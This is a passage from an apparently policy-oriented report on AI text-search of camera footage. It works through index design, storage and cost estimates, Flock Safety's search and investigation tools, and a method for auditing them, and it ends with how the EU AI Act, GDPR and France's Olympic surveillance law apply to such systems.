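A third design has no index. Instead, a generative VLM processes the frames and answers the user's question about each one. This suits questions that embeddings handle badly, such as those about absence. NVIDIA lists a known problem in which a search for "people without a yellow hat" may return the same clips as a search for people with one. A VLM given the clip can determine whether the hat is there, but it has to process all the footage again for the next question.

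An agent combines the other designs. In NVIDIA's version, a language model extracts times, cameras, actions and clothing from the request, chooses which index to search and sends the best results to the VLM. In NVIDIA's *Search Performance*, a single request took 2.4 to 3.6 seconds on average, depending on the chip. Searching the chunk embeddings took about 0.03 seconds of that, and the VLM check took about 1.6. With 50 requests at once, the average rose to between 34 and 38 seconds. The test used only 17 short clips, so a city's index would probably take longer to search.

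| Design | Good at | Bad at | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding index | Objects, clothing, general scenes, in almost any wording | Negation, fine detail, deciding that nothing matches | One fast pass over the footage |
| Stored captions or tags | Exact words; people can read the index | Anything the captions leave out | One slow pass over the footage |
| VLM on every frame | Absence, relations, written signs | Large archives | A full pass for every question |
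| Agent with several tools | Mixed requests with times and places | Clips that its first search missed | The index, plus seconds of VLM time per query |

### Storage

An index is small. At one frame a second, a camera produces 86,400 frames a day. If each embedding has 512 numbers of two bytes, a day takes

86,400 × 512 × 2 = 88.5 million bytes, or about 88 MB.

The index for 100 cameras over 30 days takes up about 265 GB, which fits on one ordinary drive. The one-hour recording in NVIDIA's speed test takes up 1,048 MB, so a day of such video needs about 25 GB, and the index adds less than half a per cent to that.

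If the system also stores embeddings for crops, and an average of five objects are in view, each frame needs six embeddings instead of one, and the month's total rises from 265 GB to 1.6 TB. With NVIDIA's longer object embeddings, which have 1,152 numbers instead of 512, it would be about 3.6 TB. A busy station with 30 people in every frame would need far more, and an empty corridor at night much less. Tracking reduces the total if the software stores a few embeddings for each person's walk through the scene instead of one per frame. Using one embedding for each five-second chunk reduces the original 265 GB to 53 GB. These totals exclude timestamps and the extra structure a database needs for fast lookup, but they are small enough that an operator has little reason to delete an index to save space.

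### Processing, and the ten-cent hour

Stanley's early 2025 estimate of roughly 10 cents for an hour of video is easy to reproduce. Google bills by the *token*, a small unit of input. According to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, video at one frame a second used 258 tokens per second, or 928,800 tokens an hour. At Google's listed price for Gemini 2.0 Flash of $0.10 per million tokens, an hour of video cost 9.3 cents.

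The table applies the same token count to newer models. Prices are from Google Cloud for Gemini 4 Argon and from Google for the rest. The results are estimates because newer models may count frames differently.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | One hour of video | One camera for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | $0.09 | $2.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $0.23 | $5.57 |
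| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $0.28 | $6.69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until the end of 2026 | $0.75 | $0.70 | $16.72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, from January 2027 | $1.50 | $1.39 | $33.44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from December 2026 | $4.00 | $3.72 | $89.16 |

The model's answers cost extra. Google charges half price for Flash and Flash-Lite when the customer can wait for results, which suits recorded footage but not live alerts. A fair update of Stanley's figure is 12 to 28 cents an hour for the cheapest current models and several dollars for the best one. Prices haven't fallen since 2025, but customers get a better model for the money.

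Google also sells embeddings, at $0.00012 per image. Embedding one frame a second costs 43 cents per hour of video, or 22 cents at the half-price rate. For 100 cameras and 30 days, the half-price index costs about $15,600, while asking Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite one question about the same footage costs about $10,000. The index is cheaper from the second question on, because each later query only needs an embedding of a few words. Embedding crops too would raise the price of the index in proportion to their number. An operator with its own chips doesn't pay by the image, and NVIDIA's software took 42 to 59 seconds to index an hour of video.

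### New questions for old footage

The software computes the index before anyone knows what users will search for. In one of the patent's claims, the system stores the embeddings "prior to receiving the query".

Suppose the town from the first section has bought a search product and connected its junction camera. On 3 May, people walk past the camera on their way to a demonstration. On 20 May, someone at the police station types "person carrying a rainbow flag". The system compares that phrase with the embeddings it stored on the afternoon of 3 May, when nobody had flags in mind. With a closed-vocabulary detector, someone would have had to decide in advance to add flags, and a council or a court could have examined that decision before the recording began. In the indexed system, the first decision to look for flags is the query itself, made 17 days after the people were filmed.

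Leaving footage out of the index gives only weak protection against later searches, and a town that wants to rule them out has to delete the video. At NVIDIA's speeds, one machine could index a month of recordings from one camera in 8 to 12 hours. NVIDIA's *How to Perform Multi-Parameter Visual Search Queries Across City Camera Feeds* advertises this kind of extension, offering visual search "across existing smart city infrastructure".

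The index has to be deleted as well as the video, and the two can have different expiry dates. NVIDIA's software keeps embeddings for 48 hours by default, but this setting can be changed. After the embeddings expire, the videos stay on the system but are no longer searchable unless they are uploaded again. If an operator removes a live camera, the software keeps its recordings and embeddings, so users can still find people in its footage until the scheduled clean-up. At the size worked out above, a year of embeddings from 100 cameras would take up only about 3.2 TB, so a vendor could keep the index long after the video has gone.

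An index without its video still shows when and where something like the query appeared, but no one can check the match against the clip. The operator also can't upgrade the index to a better model, because that requires running the model on the original footage. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, and one alternative encoder that NVIDIA supports produces 1,536 numbers instead of 1,152.

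Stored captions are easier to supervise because an assessor can read a sample and check whether they mention race, religion or disability. If the captioning instruction leaves these out, a text search can't find them. This is close to a design limit, but it lasts only until someone changes the instruction and runs the old video through the model again.

### From a search to a standing alert

A standing alert saves a query and compares it with new footage, much as licence-plate systems check passing cars against a list of wanted ones. It uses the same encoders and models as a one-off search of stored footage, so a product that offers one can usually offer the other with little extra engineering.

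In NVIDIA's *Real-Time Alert Workflow*, the user types a sentence such as "Watch warehouse_sample for anyone without a safety vest". A language model picks out the camera's name and the condition, looks up the camera's live stream and saves a rule. A vision-language model then checks the stream one segment at a time and records an incident whenever it classifies the condition as met. The rule runs until someone deletes it. Users can ask which rules are active and change a rule by replacing it.

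Alerts need a stricter standard than searches. A search only has to put the best clips near the top, and the user decides where to stop looking. An alerting system has to decide whether each piece of video warrants an alert. A camera produces 17,280 five-second pieces a day, so if the system wrongly reports one in a thousand, it sends about 17 false alerts per camera per day, or 1,728 across 100 cameras.

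Running a VLM on all the video also takes a lot of computing, and NVIDIA's alert software handles one live stream by default. NVIDIA's *Alert Verification* describes an arrangement that needs less. A lighter detector runs continuously, simple rules turn its detections into candidate alerts, and the VLM checks only those. One of NVIDIA's larger chips handled up to four streams this way at 30 frames per second. The VLM can reject false alarms, but it can't catch events the detector missed.

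The detector is Grounding DINO, the open-vocabulary model from the previous section. It looks for "person" by default, and an administrator can add other objects by typing their names into a settings file. NVIDIA suggests switching to RT-DETR, a lighter closed-vocabulary detector, to run more cameras on one chip. A town that switched would have a fixed category list again, but the package still includes Grounding DINO, and switching back takes a one-line change in a settings file and a restart.

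## Finding out what an installed system can be asked

In the first section's example, an assessor wrote "this camera counts cars" about a town's junction camera. Now that the town has bought a search product, the assessor has to replace that sentence with an inventory. The inventory should list separately what the model can recognise, what the product lets each user ask, and what footage and records a query reaches, because these can differ a lot. A model may be able to find people even though no user has permission to search for them, and a search that covers only vehicles may reach cameras in most of the country.

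| Question | Evidence to demand | What a vendor's description can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model recognise? | Names and versions of all models; a list of what the index stores; a live trial with queries the vendor hasn't seen | Labels and embeddings that no menu shows; a second model that handles longer requests |
| What can each user ask? | Permission settings for every role; alert settings; a test login for each role | Installed features that someone has switched off; accounts held by the vendor's staff |
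| What does a query reach? | Camera list; sharing lists in both directions; storage periods; a list of linked databases | Privately owned cameras; outside agencies; commercial records |

A vendor can answer one of these questions accurately and still leave the buyer with a wrong idea about the other two. Flock Safety is a good test case for the inventory because it began with licence plate readers and now sells much more.

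### How Flock's network grew

Flock's standard plate reader, the Falcon, covers two lanes and can photograph a car going faster than 60 miles an hour, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*. Flock Safety's *Product Hub* also lists video cameras, drones, gunshot detectors, a service that streams live emergency calls, and FlockOS, which connects an agency's devices and data. In a letter to Flock's competitor Axon, Josh Hawley, a US senator investigating the industry, put the network at more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month (Hawley, 2026), or about 5,600 scans per camera per day on average.

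Stanley (2025) warned in July 2025 that Flock was beginning to offer "AI suspicion-generation functions", which apparently analysed people's driving patterns. On 7 August, Flock announced that police would be able to search its records and images in natural language, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). If a town assessed its plate readers in spring 2025, its assessment therefore predates both functions, even if the cameras have not changed since.

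### What the model can recognise

The assessor should first ask which models the product uses, including any from other suppliers, and what the software stores about each picture. A plate reader might keep only the plate number, place and time, or it might also keep labels, captions or embeddings, which determine what a later search can find. Hawley asked Axon how it treats derived data such as "vehicle fingerprints or model embeddings", and a town could copy that question into its own tender.

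Labels need particular attention because some are judgements. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) described 1,200 logs in which police used "loitering" labels to pull up footage of people in cars and on foot. An assessor who finds such a label should ask who or what attaches it, and after how many minutes of standing still. Training material is another source of evidence. 404 Media, a technology news site, found instructions for workers on categorising images of people as well as vehicles, which Flock had accidentally exposed online. Some of Flock's models therefore probably learned to recognise people, but a buyer can't tell from the instructions which products use those models.

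Flock's plate readers are the difficult case because their pictures can contain people, although Thomas wrote that they "never allow" People FreeForm, Flock's text search for people. *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that Ross Teeple, the sheriff of Pinal County in Arizona, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that he had asked Flock about this. Teeple said the company told him the resolution was too low to recognise anyone, although he was looking at pictures in which he could recognise the person. He ended the contract. A buyer can check such a claim in an afternoon by asking for full-resolution daytime and night-time pictures from its own cameras.

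Whether a text search could find those people depends on what the software indexes. If it embeds the whole picture, a pedestrian at the roadside may already be searchable, and only a setting keeps users from trying. That would be a permission limit, which Flock could lift at any time. If the software embeds only a crop of the vehicle, users couldn't search for pedestrians until someone built a new index from the stored pictures, which would be closer to a design limit. A town should ask Flock in writing which method it uses.

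The next step after reading the documents is a live trial on the town's own cameras. Vendors offer demonstrations, but they choose the queries. Thomas describes one in Dunwoody, Georgia, where a Flock employee typed "Star of David", which the software blocked, and "Cowboy hat", which it allowed. The city could see that the software handled those two phrases as Flock expected, but it learned little about the thousands of phrases that nobody tried.

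A better trial uses phrases the vendor hasn't seen, and volunteers so that nobody has to search for strangers. The assessor might ask five colleagues to walk past the junction camera with a crutch, a folded banner, a headscarf, a toolbox and a child's scooter, note the times, then search for each item. Each search will return a refusal, a warning, no match or a match. A refusal or a warning points to a query filter, while a match on the right colleague proves that the system can find a person by that item.

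"No match" is the hardest result to interpret, because the model may represent a concept that its detector doesn't report, as Wu and colleagues found with SAM 3. The assessor should try other wordings and, if the product accepts one, an example picture. Some software returns the closest ten clips whatever the user types, so a long list of results doesn't prove that it can recognise what was described. The assessor should check whether the colleague with the crutch ranks above everyone without one.

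For plate readers, the trial should include vehicle phrases that indirectly describe the owner. Thomas acknowledges that bumper stickers can show religion or nationality, and Flock trains its filter to catch searches for them. A camera that can search only for vehicles can therefore still pick out drivers by their beliefs unless the filter blocks the search.

### What the product lets each user ask

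What police can search for with FreeForm, Flock's text search, depends on the camera. On plate readers, they can use Vehicle FreeForm to look for a "blue car spray-painted with yellow graffiti", for example. Video cameras add People FreeForm, which lets an officer look for a "man wearing a cowboy hat". Both kinds of result appear in one interface, according to Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*. Police had used FreeForm to search for people at least hundreds of times when 404 Media published *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*.

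The product page quotes an operator at the Elk Grove police department who used to look through as many as 6,000 hits to find one car and now gets three. This helps investigators, but it also removes a limit on searches. Few officers would look through 6,000 pictures without a good reason, and checking three takes little effort.

Some video cameras, such as Flock's Condor, can turn, tilt and zoom. Flock's marketing describes how the Condor can zoom in on people's faces automatically, according to a 404 Media report that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*. An inventory that lists only "video camera" would miss these abilities, so the assessor should record each camera's model and who may steer it.

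FreeForm also has alerts. In September 2026, the magazine WIRED reconstructed part of Flock's police interface from the code that officers' browsers receive. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* reports that they found an "AI-powered watch list". An officer marks part of a city and types a description such as "person wearing scrubs", and the system monitors the video cameras there until someone matches. Near a hospital, this standing alert would match many people. Code in a browser doesn't prove that a feature works or that every agency has it, but Flock's own page also advertises alerts for when "your suspect appears".

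The main evidence for this part of the inventory is an export of the permission settings for every role. It should show who may search for people, who may create an alert, how long an alert can run, and whether anyone has to approve it. Police aren't the only users, since Flock also markets FreeForm to corporate security centres and shops. The assessor should then log in as each kind of user, because the search screen may not match the settings page. A good test, taken from Hawley's questions to Axon, is whether a search goes ahead if the user leaves the reason blank or just types "investigation".

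Vendor staff are users too. The Dunwoody demonstrations included one on cameras at a local Jewish community centre. Thomas defends it as a routine demo under the city's partner agreement and says an employee viewed the camera once. Flock has since decided to train its staff to give demos only in more public places, such as retail car parks. Even with that training, their accounts can presumably still open the other cameras unless someone changes the settings. A city that signs such an agreement should find out which of its own and its residents' private cameras the vendor's staff can see.

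### What a query reaches

A plate reader's narrow purpose is most misleading about how much data its users can search. A Texas sheriff's office used Flock's National Lookup tool to look for a woman who had had an abortion. The search covered more than 6,800 networks and 83,000 cameras, according to the Office of Congressman Krishnamoorthi. A town with ten cameras that enables the same tool can search 8,300 times as many cameras as it has.

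The tool can also let outside agencies search the town's data. *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network* explains that police can search nationwide only if they open their own data to others. Flock said 75 per cent of its police customers were enrolled in August 2025, and several federal agencies also had access. The assessor therefore needs a list of the networks the town can search and a list of everyone who can search the town's data. The second is easy to forget because local officers never see it while using the product.

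Reach also has to be recorded separately for each function. National Lookup finds specific vehicles. FreeForm searches the video feeds that an agency has enabled and, where the owners agree, cameras at other agencies, campuses, businesses and neighbouring properties. Flock also connects video cameras from other manufacturers, so police may now be able to run text searches on a camera that a shop bought years ago to watch its till, even though the town's own camera list won't include it.

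How far back a system can search depends on how long it keeps footage. In April 2026, Thomas gave Flock's default storage period as 30 days. On 13 August, Flock cut it to seven, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. At 20 billion scans a month, that would reduce what the network holds at any moment from about 20 billion scans to 4.7 billion if every customer kept the default. However, *How do you solve a problem like Flock?* (Crimmins, 2026) reports that Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told the Senate that customers can store their photos and videos as they see fit. The assessor should therefore check the storage period in the town's own settings, and ask separately about derived data and backups.

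A system's settings don't show what happens when its security fails. 404 Media reported that anyone could watch live streams from some Condor cameras without a username or password. The researcher Benn Jordan and a colleague found many of them with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The assessor, or someone the town hires, can run the same search for the town's cameras.

Finally, a query's reach depends on which records the system can search. According to SlashGear, Flock sells a tool called Nova that lets an officer search public records, open-source information and data from the dispatch system through one search bar. Once a product links pictures to records like these, an assessor can no longer determine a query's reach from a list of cameras.

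### OS Investigate

OS Investigate, which Flock first called Nightshift, goes much further. WIRED reported on it in August 2026. Its reporters worked with an independent researcher who goes by Buchodi, and they built a mock-up of the interface from code they found through Flock's login pages.

The tool comes with 69 prewritten prompts, according to Gizmodo's *Flock's New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates*. The Next Web adds that 19 of the prompts WIRED examined focus on patterns, and that 14 need no plate, name or physical description. For those 14, an officer enters only a place, a time and a kind of behaviour, and the tool lists the matches. Officers can edit each of the 69 prompts before submitting it, so the prompts are closer to suggestions for a free-text query than to a fixed list that an assessor could review.

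The tool can draw on vehicle scans, police case files, arrest records, emergency dispatch logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* reports that it can also search for people in an area on a map from a physical description alone. These functions work differently, and only the search by description is visual search as described in earlier sections.

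| What the officer supplies | What the tool returns | What it searches |
|---|---|---|
| An area on a map and a physical description | People who fit | Pictures |
| A neighbourhood, the last 14 days and a time of day | The vehicles seen there most often, as possible witnesses | Movements |
| Three or more shops visited within three days | Vehicles that did so | Movements |
| A licence plate | Other vehicles seen near it | Movements |
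| A licence plate | Names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers, online accounts | Records |
| More than two arrests in two years | A map of those people's homes and a "workup" on three of them | Records |

The movement searches don't need a vision-language model. Software could find possible witnesses by taking a table of plates, cameras and times, counting how often each plate appears in the neighbourhood, and sorting the plates by that count. An ordinary plate reader produces all that data. So a town could ban text searches for people, confirm that its plate readers have no such function, and still have a system that picks out individuals by their habits.

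Such a list is also weak evidence about any one driver, because the vehicles that pass most often will mostly belong to people who live or work nearby. The tool filters out buses, semi-trucks, trailers and vans owned by businesses, which leaves private drivers.

WIRED's reporters reconstructed the tool from code and never had access to a working version. The code showed the prompts, forms and intended workflows, but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks that Flock's servers apply. For example, the form has a field for a reason and doesn't appear to require any length or detail, but a server might reject a vague reason after the officer submits it. Code of this kind also can't show how often the results are right. Flock didn't dispute the features that WIRED described, so the reconstruction is good evidence of what Flock has built, but it doesn't establish what Flock prevents.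 A police force that is testing the tool could find out much of the rest by submitting a few blank and nonsensical reasons.

Flock replied that OS Investigate is still in development with a small group of police partners, that it is separate from the plate-reader product, and that its capabilities may change before any wider release. A spokesperson also described it as a way to work across information that agencies "already have access to". That may be true of each database, but the description omits what joining them makes possible. An officer with access to arrest records, plate scans and address files used to need a name or a plate to get from one to the next. With the pattern prompts, the officer can find a home address without having either at the start.

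### What Flock has told the public

According to The Next Web, Flock has said for years that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals". That claim is hard to reconcile with a search for a man in a cowboy hat. Flock responds that its critics confuse separate products. It says its plate readers never allow searches for people, and none of its text search uses facial recognition, which identifies people by comparing their faces with stored ones. Matches are leads for a person to assess, and the product page calls them only "potentially relevant". OS Investigate isn't on general sale.

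Much of this is accurate if each statement is applied only to the product it describes. Finding a cowboy hat is a different task from matching a face, and a police force without face matching lacks a powerful way to put names to strangers. But the older statement was about what the cameras cannot do, and it used the verbs "recognize", "identify" and "track". The first is defensible if it means recognising a face. The claim that the cameras cannot "identify" is true of a plate reader on its own, but not of the whole system once a tool attaches a name and address to the plate. The claim about "track" is the weakest, because the Condor can follow a person with its lens and the watch list can be used to look out for someone of a given description. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* also questions Flock's claim that its systems for finding people by clothing and vehicle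 movements "cannot" be used to "track people or vehicles over time".

Describing results as leads is reasonable advice, but its usefulness depends on what officers do with those leads. Lindsey Isaacs, a Florida woman, told the Senate hearing that she had spent 13 days in jail over a fatal crash after a Flock camera photographed her Dodge Durango about three miles away. Her car was black and a witness had described the one in the crash as maroon, a discrepancy that anyone comparing the two descriptions could have seen.

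In September 2026, Langley wrote to Hawley more plainly that it is "possible to search for humans in images taken by Flock cameras", and the senator read the letter aloud at the hearing on the 23rd. Flock then told Crimmins that Langley meant cameras other than plate readers, that searches must be for visible things such as shirt colour or glasses and "not a biometric template", and that the software blocks searches for race, skin tone or ethnicity. Flock had demonstrated all this to Hawley's staff. Crimmins calls the letter Flock's first admission of the capability, which seems too strong because Thomas had described People FreeForm on the company's blog in April.

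The letter does contradict a statement still on Flock's website at the time, that the cameras "are not designed to search for people, scan faces, or track individuals". "Not designed to" describes an intended purpose rather than a design limit. A system can do many things that nobody designed it for, and Flock was selling one of them. An assessor who sees such wording should ask the vendor to rewrite it with "cannot" or "does not permit", name the product and camera it applies to, and say what would have to change for it to become false. In his letter to Axon, Hawley words the question well, asking what physical or technical limitations on biometric tracking "exist or are imposed".

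### A different supplier's documents

NVIDIA's documentation for its video search software names the models, gives the length of the embeddings and how long the software keeps them, and lists known failures. An assessor could fill in much of the first row of the inventory from this alone. But other companies adapt and install the software, so the documentation doesn't cover which of a town's officers may search, which cameras the installer connected or whether a neighbouring force has access. Flock runs its network itself, so it can answer those questions, but its public pages for buyers are much vaguer about the models. Axis falls between the two, with a complete list of categories for its older program but none for its free-text search.

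A city that changes suppliers still needs to do all of this work. Crimmins reports that many cities are leaving Flock for Axon, and that Axon and Motorola sell the same or similar technology. Hawley's office announced in *Hawley Expands Investigation into Surveillance Cameras, Warns Flock Competitors* (2026) that he had written to both companies and to Verkada, another camera maker. A city that switches should repeat the trial with the same phrases and five colleagues, and compare the results before it signs.

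## Applying laws written around a stated purpose

An inventory records what a system can do, but most laws on cameras and AI are written around what the system is for. With a car counter, the two were nearly the same. A free-text search product has a short stated purpose but can run searches that neither its maker nor its buyer has thought of. The town has to find out whether its legal duties depend on the stated purpose or on the searches the product can run.

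### Four definitions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties for a longer list of "high-risk" uses, and imposes few duties for most other systems. The Act calls the company that develops or sells a system the *provider*, and the organisation that uses it, here the town, the *deployer*.

The Act defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The evidence for it includes the instructions, the technical documentation and the "promotional or sales materials", which are often the most revealing. If the manual describes a tool for finding recorded footage but the sales page shows a detective looking for a suspect, police work is part of the intended purpose too. The town should save the product pages and demonstration videos on the day it signs, in case the vendor rewrites them.

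The intended purpose also decides whether a system is on the high-risk list. *Draft guidelines AI systems*, a summary of the European Commission's draft guidance by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the intended purpose as the only relevant factor, so the model's other abilities don't count. Promising that a person will check every result doesn't keep a system off the list either. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that human involvement is one of the duties for high-risk systems and doesn't affect how a system is classified.

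*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use of a system "not in accordance with its intended purpose" that may still result from predictable human behaviour, such as an officer using a traffic search to look for an ex-partner. The Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to plan for such misuse, even though almost any search is foreseeable once a system has a text box. A provider that states a harmless purpose, and so stays off the high-risk list, has no such duty.

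A *general-purpose AI system* contains a general-purpose model and has "the capability to serve a variety of purposes". This definition depends on capability, but it covers only some search products. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, images or video. Many generative VLMs meet that test. CLIP and SAM 3 accept almost any phrase, but they produce embeddings and masks, so they probably don't meet it. Even where the definition applies, most of the extra duties fall on the model's maker, not on a town that uses it.

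A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before sale. A *substantial modification* is a change after sale that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Typing a new search phrase doesn't change the system, so a town could go from searching for cars to searching for headscarves without triggering a new assessment. Model updates that the provider planned for in the first assessment may also fall outside the definition.

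A deployer can take on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A written police procedure for a new kind of search could make such a change, but it is much less clear that one officer's query could.

### A jacket, an ethnicity and a headscarf

The Act bans systems that categorise individual people "based on their biometric data" to infer their race, political opinions, religious beliefs or certain other traits. It classes other biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected characteristics as high-risk. *Biometric data* are personal data that software derives from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. How the Act treats a search therefore depends partly on whether the search relies on people's bodies or on what they wear.

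| Query | Biometric ban | High-risk biometrics | Data-protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "person in a red jacket" | No | No | Ordinary personal data |
| "Black man" | Probably, outside law enforcement | Probably, where the ban doesn't apply | Sensitive data about ethnic origin |
| "woman in a headscarf" | Probably not | Probably not | Sensitive if the search serves to infer religion |

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices exclude categorisation by clothes or accessories, such as scarves and crosses, from the biometric rules. A shop could therefore use a text search to list every customer who came in wearing a headscarf without breaking the ban, although the list would be a fairly good guide to religion. The ban does cover software that guesses beliefs from faces, but the text search only has to detect a visible scarf.

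If a user searches for "Black man", the vendor could argue that its index only ranks pictures by similarity and doesn't assign anyone to a category. That argument is weak because the user still receives a list of people the software selected by apparent race. The vendor could also point out that the ban exempts "labelling or filtering" of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. But the Act's example is sorting images by hair or eye colour, and an exemption that covered searches by race would remove most of the ban. Police have a better argument because the exemption also mentions categorising biometric data in law enforcement. A police search for a suspect whom a witness described as Black is probably high-risk rather than banned.

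A user can change a search's legal category by changing its wording. A search for "nervous man" requires the software to infer an emotion from a face or posture. Emotion recognition is generally high-risk, and it is banned in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Searching the same cameras for "man in a green coat" is neither high-risk nor banned.

The high-risk list also covers police systems, including those that assess whether someone will commit an offence and those that profile people during investigations. Searching for a red jacket after a robbery doesn't fit either entry well. A tool like Flock's OS Investigate, which picks out drivers by where they go and how often, comes much closer to profiling. The Act exempts some listed systems from high-risk status if they pose little risk, but Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk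 AI systems* notes that this exemption isn't available for profiling.

### What applies in December 2026

The original bans have applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties for these uses don't apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that. The amendments postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms that the new date covers biometrics and law enforcement. The omnibus also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual imagery and don't affect video search.

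Products already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* discusses how the omnibus clarified this exemption. The exemption gives vendors a reason to launch products before December 2027 and, later, to describe a new search feature as a minor change.

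The guidance isn't final either. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. A town that classifies its system now should record which version of the guidelines it used.

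### Whether traffic footage may be searched for people

Data-protection law already covers the headscarf search that the AI Act's biometric rules miss. Under the *purpose limitation* rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes.

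The duty to specify a purpose begins when the system builds the index, before anyone searches it. CNIL, the French data-protection authority, considers analysing images of people to be processing personal data, even if the system destroys the images almost immediately. If the town makes embeddings of every pedestrian, it needs a specified purpose when it makes them, and "whatever we may want to find later" isn't one. "Security" is hardly better, since the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, says in its guidelines on video devices that "safety" alone isn't specific enough.

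If the town wants to use its traffic footage for something new, and has neither consent nor a suitable law to rely on, it has to consider five factors:

1. the link between the old purpose and the new one
2. the context in which it collected the data, including what people could expect
3. the nature of the data, especially whether they are sensitive
4. the consequences for the people concerned
5. the safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonyms

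Suppose the town's planners want to count how many cyclists turn left at the junction. This use is probably compatible, because it is closely linked to traffic counting, would hardly surprise passers-by, and can produce a number with no pictures attached. If someone at the town hall instead types "person carrying a rainbow flag", the search has no link to traffic, it selects people by a sign of their political opinions or sexual orientation, and the consequences could be serious. Encrypting the database wouldn't make up for that. Both uses may run on the same index, so the town can't test compatibility just once for the whole product.

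The Data Protection Board also gives the example of footage showing someone in a wheelchair, which isn't automatically sensitive health data but falls under the stricter rules if the operator processes it to deduce sensitive information. A text query can therefore change the legal status of a recording that has been on the server for weeks.

Police work mostly falls under a separate EU directive, which allows data to be used for a new law-enforcement purpose if a law authorises it and the processing is necessary and proportionate. Whether police may use software for a new purpose therefore depends largely on how precisely the national law describes what the software may do.

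### France's list of eight events

In May 2023, France passed a law for the 2024 Paris Olympics that allowed software to analyse camera images in real time at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. France tried to be very precise about what the software could detect, and listed it in a decree. The table below follows the English version of the list in CNIL's *What are "augmented" cameras and what are they used for?*

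*Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025) is an official committee's evaluation of the experiment. By the end of 2024, the Paris police, the city of Cannes, the national railway SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP had used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras.

| Listed event | Results |
|---|---|
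| Abandoned objects | Poor. RATP: 151 of 193 alerts false (78%). SNCF: 423 of 629 false (67%) |
| Presence or use of weapons | Uneven. Only Cannes tested it; false alarms included a man scratching his nose |
| Moving against the flow | Good. Paris police: none of 21 alerts false |
| Person or vehicle in a prohibited or sensitive area | Fairly good. RATP: 324 of 1,546 false (21%). SNCF: 233 of 893 false (26%) |
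| Person on the ground after a fall | Very poor. In Cannes, the software mistook the pavement for a person |
| Crowd movement | Too few alerts to judge |
| Too many people in one place | Fairly good. RATP: 41 of 346 false (12%). Paris police: 42 of 401 false (10%) |
| Fire | Very poor. Paris police: 3 of 7 alerts false; the software reacted to headlights and shop signs |

Even correct alerts were rarely useful. RATP considered only 11 of its 1,546 alerts about people in prohibited areas operationally relevant, partly because so many police and staff were already on site. Operators seldom measured how many events the system missed, and each chose its own cameras and settings. An information report by a committee of the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too limited to justify either keeping or abandoning the system.

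Still, the list did restrict what operators could do. SNCF and RATP cancelled tests of a European system that would have found the owner of an abandoned bag by clothing colour and general shape, because the law didn't provide for that. The evaluators described such matching as non-biometric, so the French list ruled out a search that the AI Act's biometric rules would probably have allowed. The list also limited private companies. Veesion, which sells software for spotting suspicious gestures, challenged CNIL's finding that its product didn't comply with the GDPR. An urgent-applications judge at France's highest administrative court rejected the challenge and noted that the 2023 law covered only large events. Even so, some local authorities seem to have kept using software outside the law.

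The experiment was meant to end on 31 March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it in a transport bill, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension as unrelated to the bill (La Quadrature du Net, *Contribution extérieure 2025-885 DC*, 2025). The end date later moved to 31 December 2027. In 2026, the government proposed extending the experiment again, to 31 December 2030, in an amendment to the RIPOST public-order bill, published by the Assemblée nationale. The amendment also covered places at risk because of exceptional circumstances, with renewable three-month authorisations, whereas the 2023 law limited authorisations to one month. Opposition deputies Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues wanted to keep the 2027 date and argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the system worked.

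Parliament adopted RIPOST, and the Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of it in summer 2026. *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group that opposes the system, lists algorithmic video surveillance among the law's main measures. The bill changed during the debate, so a French operator should rely on the published law for the current end date and permitted places.

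### What the list means for a model that can detect anything

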